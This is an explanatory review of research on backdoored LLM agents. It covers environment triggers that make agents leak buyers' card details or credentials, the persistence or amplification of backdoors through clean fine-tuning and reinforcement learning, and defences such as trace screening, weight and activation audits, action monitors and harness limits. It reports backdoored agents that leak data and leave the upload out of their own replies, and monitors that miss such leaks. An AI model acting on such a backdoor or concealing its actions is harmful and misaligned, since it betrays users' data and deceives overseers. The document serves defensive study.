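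In most of the tests by Fogel and colleagues, the trigger was a phrase in the user's request, but in one it came from the environment. They gave a browser agent a shopping task in a mock store and a template that responded to two labels found on ordinary payment forms. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that didn't reach the checkout, it sent nothing. Four trials are enough to show that the attack is possible, but too few to show how reliable it is.

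The rule fires reliably, but the model doesn't always follow the instruction it adds. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, two models carried out the attacker's aim in 61% and 69% of triggered trials, and a third, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, in only 19%. Most of Qwen3-8B's failures occurred because its reasoning covered only the user's task or reached the token limit before finishing, not because it refused. Without the trigger, each model carried out the attacker's aim in at most 0.8% of trials.

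### Confirmed cases outside the laboratory

There is no publicly confirmed case of an environment-triggered backdoor in a deployed agent. Matsuoka reviewed research papers, security advisories and incident reports up to 5 August 2026, and found no forensic confirmation of a malicious learned backdoor in any released model. The Gaperon models do contain triggers, but the developers announced them and made them harmless. Searches of the web and of research papers since then found only laboratory studies and ordinary malware, though they could miss a case reported only in the news.

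In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) catalogued 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 sources, and 19 of the attacks relied on an implanted trigger. They stress that these counts describe the literature, not how often attacks happen in the real world.

The closest real incidents involved other parts of the system. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a rule that a model has learned from malicious code hidden in a model's files, and the second has certainly occurred. Matsuoka cites about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, including one that gave an attacker control of the computer when someone loaded it. He also describes two cases that came nearer to agents:

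- In July 2025, an attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. It never ran, because it contained a syntax error.
- In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages changed the settings of coding agents so that it would run again whenever a developer started a session. This resembles a trigger, but ordinary code carried it out and no model had learned anything.

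In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes a scan of roughly 156,000 models on Hugging Face in early 2026 for poisoned chat templates. After removing duplicates, he inspected about 50 distinct templates and found none that was malicious. He calls the attack a "plausible but currently unexploited risk". Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to the site as a test and later took them down. The site's security scans raised no warning about the one model whose results they show.

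For backdoors in the weights, the lack of cases is weaker evidence, because nobody can read a model's rules the way Hodgkinson read the templates. Even a victim who noticed the theft might not identify the cause. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor, a poisoned memory and a prompt injection can all leave the same tool call in the log. An investigator would need the exact model, memory and context from the session to tell them apart, and many users won't have kept these.

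## Does later training on clean data remove the backdoor?

Later training on clean data sometimes greatly weakens a backdoor, but developers can't rely on it to remove one. In published tests of ordinary clean fine-tuning, attack success rates afterwards range from a few per cent to 100%. In one experiment, a different kind of training made a nearly inactive backdoor fire often. This matters most to developers who download an open model and train it for their own tasks, because the model may already contain a backdoor that someone else put there.

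### What clean data penalises

Suppose a developer downloads the boots agent, which leaks the buyer's address when a listing contains a certain sentence about leather care. The developer fine-tunes it on clean shopping traces, none of which contains that sentence. The loss on an action is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. With invented probabilities, it might look like this:

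| Listing in the trace | Action in the trace | Probability the model gives it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listing | Add to basket | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary listing with an unfamiliar size menu | Choose a size | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Listing with the leather-care sentence | Add to basket | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The first two rows improve the agent's shopping but don't contradict the rule. The third row would strongly train the model to drop the rule, but the developer has no such trace and would have to know the sentence to make one.

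Clean training can still damage the rule by accident, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with an approximation. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on the payload when the trigger is present, so that a low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor. After one small step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$,

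$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

where $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the clean step weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the backdoor stays as it was, and if they agree, clean training strengthens it.

The gradient product was negative in all three backdoored models before clean training began. The researchers also made variants of one of these models and trained each on the same clean data. Among variants with similar gradient products, attack success after this training ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. The approximation covers only one of the thousands of steps in training, so it is more useful for explaining the results than for predicting them.

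### Backdoors that survived

In an early test for *BadAgent* (2024), Wang and colleagues poisoned agents with half of a dataset and then fine-tuned them on a separate, clean 30%. The shopping agents, whose trigger was a product listing, bought the attacker's product in about 95% of triggered trials before the clean training and 94% after it. The terminal agents, whose trigger was in the user's request, also stayed at 90% or above. It made little difference whether the clean training adjusted the same layers of the model as the attack had. But the clean training was light, since 30% of the shopping data is only about 105 traces.

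Boisvert and colleagues used more clean data. They imagined a developer who downloads an already backdoored model, and they tested this with tools and on the web:

- **Tools:** They took models with a backdoor learned from the shop's traces and fine-tuned them to handle airline customers. The clean data came in sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 samples. Each set had only 70 airline samples, and the rest were general examples of tool use. Attack success stayed above 90%.
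- **Web:** They retrained the backdoored model on the clean version of the web data that it had first learned from. Attack success stayed at 100%.

These backdoors were unusually strong before the clean training. The researchers had used about 2,000 poisoned samples for tools (a 50% poison rate) and about 11,300 for the web (25%), although 100 and 454 had been enough for a reliable backdoor in their other experiments. The extra poisoned samples also helped the backdoor carry over to new tasks. Before any clean training, the 7-billion-parameter shop agent leaked data in 82% of triggered airline trials at a 5% poison rate and in 98% at 50%. The 3-billion-parameter agent did so in 1% and 55%. The researchers don't explain how that 55% fits with their statement that the rate "remains above 90%" after clean training. Either the statement leaves out the smaller model or clean training made that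 model's backdoor stronger.

The clean training was also light. For the tool agents, the learning rate was a tenth of the one used to install the backdoor, and even the largest clean set gave only about 310 updates. A variant with the original learning rate left attack success at 100%, but it trained only a small set of added weights on at most 1,000 samples. In the web test, the poisoned dataset had already included the clean originals, so the model probably had little left to learn from them. Boisvert and colleagues, however, call this test a strong defence because the clean data was so close to the poisoned data.

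### A backdoor that mostly faded

Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with coding agents. Their trigger was a short comment in a piece of code, which could be in the task description or in something the agent read while working. The payload sent a file of credentials to the attacker. They installed the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, one with the comment and one without, and then fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean coding traces for 3,000 updates. Each test used 100 triggered sessions:

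| Parameters | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The leak rate didn't fall steadily, and further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter agent on the same data lowered it, but not to zero. Even at 7%, ten independent encounters with the trigger would give about a 52% chance of at least one leak. The rate also depended on where the comment appeared. When it was in the earliest possible place in the session, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked credentials in only 2% of trials after the clean training.

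All of these agents were weak, so the results are limited evidence about capable ones. The largest model solved 101 of 300 test problems before the researchers added the backdoor and 20 afterwards. Clean training didn't restore its ability, so an attacker would struggle to persuade anyone to use it.

The amount of poison doesn't explain why this backdoor faded and the others survived, since Boisvert and colleagues used a similar number of poisoned samples for their tool agents. The clean training differed much more:

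| Study | Trigger | Clean data | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, shop | Product listing | About 105 shopping traces | 95% | 94% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tools, 7 billion | Privacy notice in a customer record | Up to 5,000 samples, mostly general tool use | 98% | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Accessibility passage in a page | Web data the model had already seen | 100% | 100% |
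| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Comment in code | 5,000 new coding traces | 100% | 20% |

Zhan and colleagues trained for about ten times as many updates as the longest tool run, on new tasks of the same kind as those in the poisoned examples. Their trigger's effect was probably also easier to weaken. Clean coding traces are full of comments that the agent should ignore, so they come close to contradicting the rule even though they never contain the trigger. General examples of tool use are unlikely to contain anything much like the privacy notice. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has varied the length of training, the clean data and the trigger one at a time.

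The attacker can also prepare for clean training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model further before release, to make it stronger and more compatible with clean updates. It then kept a 74% success rate after the developer's fine-tuning. How an attacker teaches the rule may matter as much as how a developer tries to remove it. The pretraining experiment also suggests this, because stating the rule there worked much better than demonstrating it.

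### Adding a known backdoor and then removing it

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write the trace that contradicts the rule. One proposed workaround is to install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used office, banking and everyday tools. The original backdoors made the model take actions such as deleting files, changing a password or transferring money.

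The known backdoor took hold in 100 of their 115 experiments. Installing it was often enough to disrupt the original one, even before the researchers removed it:

| What happened to the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original payload | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger now set off the known backdoor's payload at least half the time. A defender would choose a harmless payload, so this would be an improvement.

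The researchers then trained the model on traces in which the known trigger appeared and the agent didn't carry out the payload. After this training, the original backdoor succeeded in under 5% of triggered trials for 35 of 40 runs. The 40 runs weren't a random sample of the 100 experiments, so 35 in 40 isn't a general success rate for the method. The researchers tested the models only after each round of two passes through the data, so the results don't show how quickly a backdoor fades.

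Three things seemed to affect survival:

- **Type of trigger:** The original backdoor never persisted when the known trigger was of the same type, such as two cities or two languages.
- **Teacher:** The researchers took five backdoors that had survived and taught them again with traces from a different teacher model. The new versions worked equally well at first, but four of the five then disappeared when the researchers installed the known backdoor.
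- **Number of backdoors:** When a model had two to four original backdoors, installing another erased only 36% of them. But when the researchers trained the model to ignore one of the original triggers, 52 of 60 tests of the other backdoors showed success rates below 5%.

The first finding may depend on how the researchers built the backdoors. They trained the model to write a fixed phrase when it recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. The known backdoor could therefore change what the model did after writing the phrase. A real attacker has no reason to use the defender's phrase, or any phrase.

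Half of the data used to install the known backdoor was ordinary clean traces, which might have erased some of the original backdoors by themselves. Training a control group of models on only the clean traces would show how much the known backdoor contributed to the removal.

The triggers in these experiments were the user's city or network address, which the harness put in the standing instructions, and the language or formality of the request. None was in a webpage or tool output. The experiments still show that removing one learned rule can damage another in the same weights, and that could also happen with environment triggers. The success rates may not carry over to them, because a city in the standing instructions is in the context from the start, whereas a sentence in a product listing arrives partway through the task, surrounded by text that changes from page to page.

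### Reinforcement learning on clean tasks

After fine-tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. The studies here used a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one.

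Boisvert and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a shop agent with a 5% poison rate, using 200 clean tasks and a reward for completing them. Over three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. They point out that the reward gives the agent no reason to stop leaking data, because it can leak the data and still finish the task. The trigger also never appeared during the reinforcement learning, so there would have been few or no leaks to penalize even if the reward had included a penalty for them.

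Reinforcement learning also barely changed the rates left after fine-tuning in Zhan and colleagues' coding experiments. The largest increase for an ordinary backdoor was from 6 to 12 in 100 trials, which could be chance. An attacker can even use this kind of training. Syros and colleagues used it to restore their agents' coding performance without losing the backdoor.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

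Reinforcement learning on clean data can strengthen a backdoor if the payload helps the model score well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes a payload that makes the model send the user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply. The server returns correct answers, so the model scores higher when it leaks the question.

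Suppose the model attempts a hard question four times. It gets the answer wrong three times by itself, then calls the server on the fourth attempt and gets it right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training therefore makes calls to the server more likely, even though nobody has altered the tasks or the reward.

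The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the simplest version, which had no trigger, both models called the server on at most 0.2% of questions before reinforcement learning. During training, Qwen's rate stayed at zero for 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% of training questions by step 300. Haiku reached about 98% in the main run and 40–65% in three repeat runs. On new kinds of question, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

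In another version, the model was meant to call the server only when the user's message contained a common instruction for answering multiple-choice questions. On new questions, Qwen's rate of calling the server rose from about 1% to 30% with this trigger and stayed at zero without it. Haiku's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without. The researchers report that 30 poisoned examples were enough for Qwen and 9 for Haiku, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands used in most agent experiments. The initial backdoor only had to be strong enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

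Amplification had several conditions:

- The initial backdoor had to be strong enough. A 600-step run that started from a model with a lower poison rate failed to amplify it.
- Calling the server had to earn more reward than answering unaided.
- The harness had to allow outside network calls during training.
- The training questions had to overlap with those in the poisoned data, and for the triggered version they had to include the trigger often.

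The second condition was easy to meet in the experiments because the server had the correct answer to every training and test question. A real attacker would need to guess which public datasets a developer uses, or run a better model than the one being trained.

Lai and colleagues argue that higher rewards cause the amplification, and their accuracy figures support this. In one run, accuracy rose from 44% to 97% as the share of questions sent to the server rose from 2% to 97%. Their evidence about timing is less clear. They report that calls to the server began to have a larger advantage around step 80, before the calls became common. But they also report no calls in the first 144 steps, so there would have been no calls at step 80 whose advantage could be measured.

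The server's replies could also teach the model new behaviour. The researchers added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to the replies, along with a request to copy it. Training reinforces whatever the model copies from a tool's output into a successful answer. Qwen went from mentioning the brand in 7% of its answers to new questions about printers to mentioning it in 68%. In a similar test, insecure code rose from 6% to 72% of answers to new coding questions, counting only answers written without the server's help. An unpoisoned model stayed at 2%. The brand attack failed on Haiku, which refused to copy the recommendation.

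For an environment trigger, the effect of reinforcement learning should depend on whether the cue appears in the pages and tool outputs of the training tasks, and on what the payload does to the reward:

| Does the trigger appear in training? | Effect of the payload on the reward | Likely effect on the backdoor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Little change | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Yes | Raises it | Stronger | Lai and colleagues, with the trigger in the user's message |
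| Yes | Lowers it | Weaker | Expected by Lai and colleagues, but not tested |
| Yes | None | Little direct pressure either way | Not tested |

The address leak in the boots example belongs in the last row if the leather-care sentence appears in the training tasks, because the leak doesn't affect the order.

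## How can developers detect or block these backdoors?

Developers can look for backdoors before and after training, and they can limit what a deployed agent can do. No published detector works well on every kind of task. Limits on the agent's actions can work even when nobody has found the trigger, but they make the agent less useful. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that comparatively few defences are designed specifically for agent backdoors. Many available tools come from chatbot research, and Feng and colleagues found that these don't carry over directly to agents because an agent's many steps can dilute the warning signs.

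### Controlling what the teacher reads and does

A developer who collects traces can restrict the teacher to a short list of sites and tools. This gives an attacker fewer places to plant content, but the student then learns from a narrower part of the web.

The developer can also restrict the teacher's actions. In the web experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the teacher leaked the user's goal through a general call to outside servers. Without that action, the same instruction would have caused at most an error, and the developer would have learned about the page from the failed attempt. But a student can't learn from its teacher how to use a tool the teacher never had.

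For each trace, the developer can record the source site or tool, the date, the teacher's version and everything the teacher read. If one trace turns out to be poisoned, the developer can use these records to remove every trace from the same source, then retrain from a model that never saw them. The records don't help find the first poisoned trace.

Developers also need to check who produced the model file they download, even if they trust the model's original publisher. *SilentCall* points out that other people quickly repackage released models in compressed formats, and any of them could add a backdoor.

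For pretraining data, Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. They doubt that filters alone can solve the problem, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker plants $n$ documents and the filter catches a share $r$ of them, the number left is

$$n(1-r)$$

Their main experiments used about half a million poisoned documents, and the smallest number that had any effect was 2,500. A filter would have to catch 99.5% of the poisoned documents to leave only 2,500. The backdoor was very weak at that level, so a filter that caught fewer could still greatly reduce the harm.

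### Screening traces before training

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content, on their poisoned datasets. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples that the model caught, followed by the share of clean samples that it wrongly flagged:

| Screening model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, tools | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, tools |
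|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

All four could barely detect direct poisoning because the triggers looked harmless. In the web dataset, 454 poisoned samples were enough for a reliable backdoor. AprielGuard would flag about 14 of them, along with about 280 of the 45,000 clean samples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean web samples more often than poisoned ones. It also flagged half of the clean tool samples, mainly because the shop's conversations contain addresses and card details.

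Environment poisoning leaves the injected instruction in the trace, so a screening model has something to detect. AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate on the web data is the best in the table. It would catch about 861 of the 1,242 poisoned samples and miss 381. (The paper gives 372, which is roughly what a 70% detection rate would leave.) Boisvert and colleagues point out that the number missed is well above the 225 samples that had some effect in their direct attack, and conclude that the remaining samples could still compromise the student.

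That conclusion is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a student on the filtered data. The 225 figure comes from an attack whose trigger was a harmless passage. Here the trigger was an injected instruction, which the student sometimes obeyed even before training, so the number of samples needed could be higher or lower.

The 861 detections could also be more useful than this calculation suggests. AprielGuard flagged none of the clean web samples, so a developer who looked at the flagged samples would quickly find the injected text. Because the experimenters used the same text throughout, a simple search for it would have found the other 381. If an attacker's wording varied, the developer could still use provenance records to remove everything from the affected sites.

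For the tool data, the most sensitive screener, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples in the dataset. It would also discard about half of the 3,800 clean ones, so the poisoned share would rise from 5% to nearly 8%.

A much simpler check, counting each type of action in the dataset, might have exposed the direct attack on the web data. The original web agent had no action for calling outside servers, so the count would have revealed hundreds of such calls, all of them poisoned. In a dataset with legitimate outside calls, a developer would have to examine the calls' destinations and contents instead. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this kind of check.

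### Looking for the backdoor in a trained model

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model can often get the base model it came from as well. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for backdoors in the difference between the two. For one weight matrix, the difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The sum on the right, called a singular value decomposition, splits the change into separate directions and ranks them by size, $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the largest directions correspond to behaviour that fine-tuning added, which would include a backdoor. They take the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processes ordinary inputs, they record how closely its activations, or internal signals, align with each direction. They then flag any input whose alignment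 falls outside the range seen so far.

In tests on chatbots with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, the method caught 93–100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal ones across nine set-ups. The calibration data were ordinary conversations.

On the agents that Boisvert and colleagues had backdoored, the method caught 100% of triggered tasks but also flagged 97% of normal tool tasks and 100% of normal web tasks. Because it flagged nearly everything, its detection rate is no evidence that it recognised the backdoor. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the calibration data. For the tool agent, they had used 1,000 samples, nearly all of them general examples of tool use, and ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal by comparison.

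The method's own mathematics helps explain what went wrong. If inputs keep coming from the same source, the chance that the $n$th one sets a new maximum or minimum in any one direction is at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 30 layers has 1,200 monitored directions. After 1,000 calibration inputs, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. After 10,000, the number of web traces Boisvert and colleagues used, it is 24%. If they kept the original number of directions, a false-alarm rate of 100% means the test pages differed substantially from the calibration traces, even though both came from the WebArena sites. A company with many clean records of the exact task might get better results, but a developer trying a model on a new task won't have such records.

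Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for the suspect's exact base model. They take a clean public model, the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ and $h_l^{a}(x)$ are the two models' activations at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, the training minimises the average of

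$$\sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{a}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and looks for those where the activations still differ most. These may include prompts that only resemble the trigger. One test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, which would have given a useful clue to an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger.

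The researchers tested eight backdoored models on a fixed pool of 518 groups of prompts. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that all the relevant groups are at the top of the list. A random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to avoid detection, its backdoor fired in fewer than half of the cases where it should have. This suggests that training a model to evade the method makes its backdoor less reliable, but the evidence comes from only one backdoor.

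The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate. It needs a clean anchor, and the models tested had only 7–9 billion parameters. The pool also included a few groups that the researchers had deliberately placed close to triggers. They don't expect the method to locate arbitrary triggers from ordinary prompts. An auditor might think to include prompts related to a sentence about leather care, but an arbitrary stock code has no such related prompts. The researchers tested the method on prompts to chat models, so its performance on long webpages and tool outputs is unknown.

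*SilentCall* describes a cruder comparison that a site for sharing models could make. The researchers fine-tuned one model on clean and poisoned conversations and another on only the clean ones, then measured how far each had moved from the base model. Their measure was the largest gap between the distributions of weight values before and after fine-tuning:

| Parameters | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
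|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.2 |
| 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.5 |

The clean 8-billion-parameter model moved further than the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single threshold would work for both sizes. An auditor needs to compare the suspect model with a clean one trained in the same way. The researchers could make a clean model because they knew which half of their data was poisoned, but an auditor would have to trust the publisher's description of the training and find similar clean data. The researchers trained only one clean model of each size, so the results don't show how much clean models vary.

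### Making the payload appear without the trigger

Another test in *SilentCall* needs only the published model. The tester runs it on ordinary requests at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely outputs more common. For example, if a model is choosing between two tokens and the odds of one are 1 to 1,000 at temperature 1, they rise to about 1 to 32 at temperature 2. A payload that normally appears only with the trigger can then occasionally appear without it.

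The six backdoored models leaked credentials on at most 0.6% of untriggered requests at the lowest temperature, and on 2.1–4.1% at temperature 2. A model trained only on clean data leaked none in 12,000 trials. At a leak rate of 2.1%, 200 independent samples would give a 98% chance of seeing at least one leak. The researchers searched for a payload they already knew, so a tester without that knowledge would have to look for any call that the request didn't justify.

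Standard benchmarks are much less informative. In *SilentCall*, four tests of safety and factual accuracy didn't distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. On one test, the two 8-billion-parameter versions scored within 0.3 points of each other. Syros and colleagues raised a backdoored agent's score on one coding benchmark to 35.6%, above the clean original's 31.0%, and the backdoor still worked in 96% of triggered trials. Benchmarks miss such backdoors because their tasks don't contain the trigger. Syros and colleagues recommend also testing a model in the harness where it will run, since its behaviour may depend on the available tools.

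### Judging each action while the agent works

A monitor can examine an agent's actions before the harness executes them. Boisvert and colleagues tested two ready-made guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, each set to stop a task if it flagged an observation or action. The shop agent still leaked data in every triggered trial. On the web, the leak rate fell only from 100% to 94% with LlamaFirewall and 95% with Granite Guardian. The leaks were hard to detect because the calls that caused them looked routine.

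The researchers also asked three GPT-5 models to judge the agent's behaviour:

| Judge | Web attacks caught | Web false alarms | Tool attacks caught | Tool false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

Two of the three models did well on web tasks, but all three did badly on tool tasks, and the largest wasn't the best in either setting. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the full context, because a call that sends customer data may be legitimate in one conversation and theft in another. This need for context probably explains part of the difference between web and tool tasks. The clean web tasks gave the agent little reason to call outside servers, so almost any such call was suspicious.

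The judges' instructions also listed attempts to steal data as something to look for in web tasks, but not in tool tasks. Since the payload in both settings was data theft, the comparison may understate how well the judges could do on tool tasks. Some of the tool percentages may also rest on very few cases, since 87.5% could be 7 out of 8.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, have the agent's own model check for inconsistencies. Their system, ReAgent, makes two comparisons:

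- **Thought and action:** At each step, the model checks whether the action $A_i$ fits the thought $T_i$ that the agent wrote before it. If the boots agent plans to choose size 43 but also sends a message to the seller, the two don't match.
- **Plan and request:** After the task, the model reads all the thoughts and works out what the user must have asked for, $I'=M(T_1,\ldots,T_n)$. It then compares $I'$ with the real request, $I$. If the agent had planned to send the address, the reconstructed request would include an instruction that the user never gave.

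The researchers tested three models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with backdoors that affected either the actions alone or the thoughts as well. The ranges cover all the combinations:

| Task | Attacks that ReAgent missed | Normal tasks that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Managing files and permissions | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Working with a database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

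This is far better than rewording the user's request before the agent reads it, a defense against which 97–99% of the database attacks still succeeded. But in the shopping tests, ReAgent wrongly flagged about one in six normal tasks. Some of these errors came from trivial differences, such as a reconstructed request that mentioned the user's price range instead of the exact limit.

ReAgent has trouble when the payload fits the request. If a user asks for trainers and a backdoored agent always buys one brand, both the plan and the purchase look reasonable. The second comparison also happens only after the task, too late to prevent a leak or a deletion. Because the model checks itself, the method works only if the backdoor hasn't damaged the model's ability to judge its own behaviour. Li and colleagues tested only triggers in the user's request. The checks don't look for a trigger, so they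 could also work when it is in a webpage.

### A fast classifier and a slower judge

*SilentCall* reports a monitor with far fewer false alarms. A small classifier, with 66 million parameters, takes about 4 milliseconds to rate each tool call as safe, worth a warning or critical. A larger language model then examines only the critical calls, reading the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The researchers tested it on 10,007 terminal calls:

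| Set-up | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.4% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.7% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.7% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.9% | 0.7% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge let through two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. With the 2-billion-parameter judge, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per call adds up over a long task. If a session had 20 legitimate calls and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

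$$1-(1-0.0173)^{20}\approx 29\%$$

With GPT-5 nano, it would be about 13%. The delays would probably be shorter in normal use. The published rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge.

The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow test in which every malicious call was the same upload of credentials to an outside storage account. It is encouraging that the classifier caught this payload without seeing it in training, but such an upload is suspicious in almost any context. The leaks that got past LlamaFirewall looked more like routine business. The result shows that a monitor can reliably catch a blatant payload, but the researchers leave open how well theirs would handle others.

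The same study shows why users shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its work. At the lowest temperature, none of the backdoored models' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same call and its result into the context of the unmodified base model, that model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can limit which actions the harness permits. If no permitted action can carry out a backdoor's payload, the payload fails, even if nobody has recognised the trigger or the backdoor. The same limits also protect against prompt injections and poisoned memories. They have to be in the harness, because a backdoored model could ignore a written instruction to behave safely.

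The papers recommend several kinds of limit. Hu and colleagues, like Syros and colleagues, suggest least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access that its task requires, and a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Zhang and Pei also recommend restricting outgoing connections to approved addresses and separating tools that read private memory from tools that send data out. In the boots example, these limits would have different effects:

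| Limit | Effect on the address leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No messaging tool for simple purchases | The agent can't message the seller | It can't ask the seller about sizes either |
| Connections only to approved addresses | Blocks a leak to an unknown server, but not a message sent through the shop | Someone has to maintain the list, and new shops don't work at first |
| Separate access to private data and outgoing messages | An agent that has read the address can't send free-form messages | Tasks that need both require special permission |
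| Confirmation before sending personal data | The user can see the message and refuse | Interruptions, including for legitimate orders |
| Sandbox | Protects other files, but doesn't stop the message by itself | The agent can't use files or programs outside it |

The agent still has to send the address to the shop, so a rule against sending addresses anywhere would stop it from completing the order. A better rule would allow the address in the shop's delivery form but not in a message. Such rules take work to write, and they get harder as tasks become more varied. A coding agent, for example, often needs to delete files and install software, which a payload might also do. Giving it a disposable copy of the project would make a deletion easy to undo, though the copy could still contain secrets worth stealing.

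Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. According to *SilentCall*, users are likely to check every call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps producing good results. Hu and colleagues suggest reserving confirmation for high-risk operations, which would keep the requests rare enough for people to take seriously. The harness should show the actual call and its contents, since a backdoored model might leave the harmful part out of its own summary.

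Zhang and Pei also suggest limiting how much data a tool can send and checking outgoing requests for long, unreadable strings. These measures could reduce the damage from a leak through an approved service, but would also block some legitimate uploads. Boisvert and colleagues warn that an agent with restricted network access can still take other harmful actions, such as deleting data, changing permissions or emailing secrets through an approved account. Each remaining permission therefore needs its own limit. The papers recommending these measures don't report how many attacks the measures would stop or how many ordinary tasks they would prevent.
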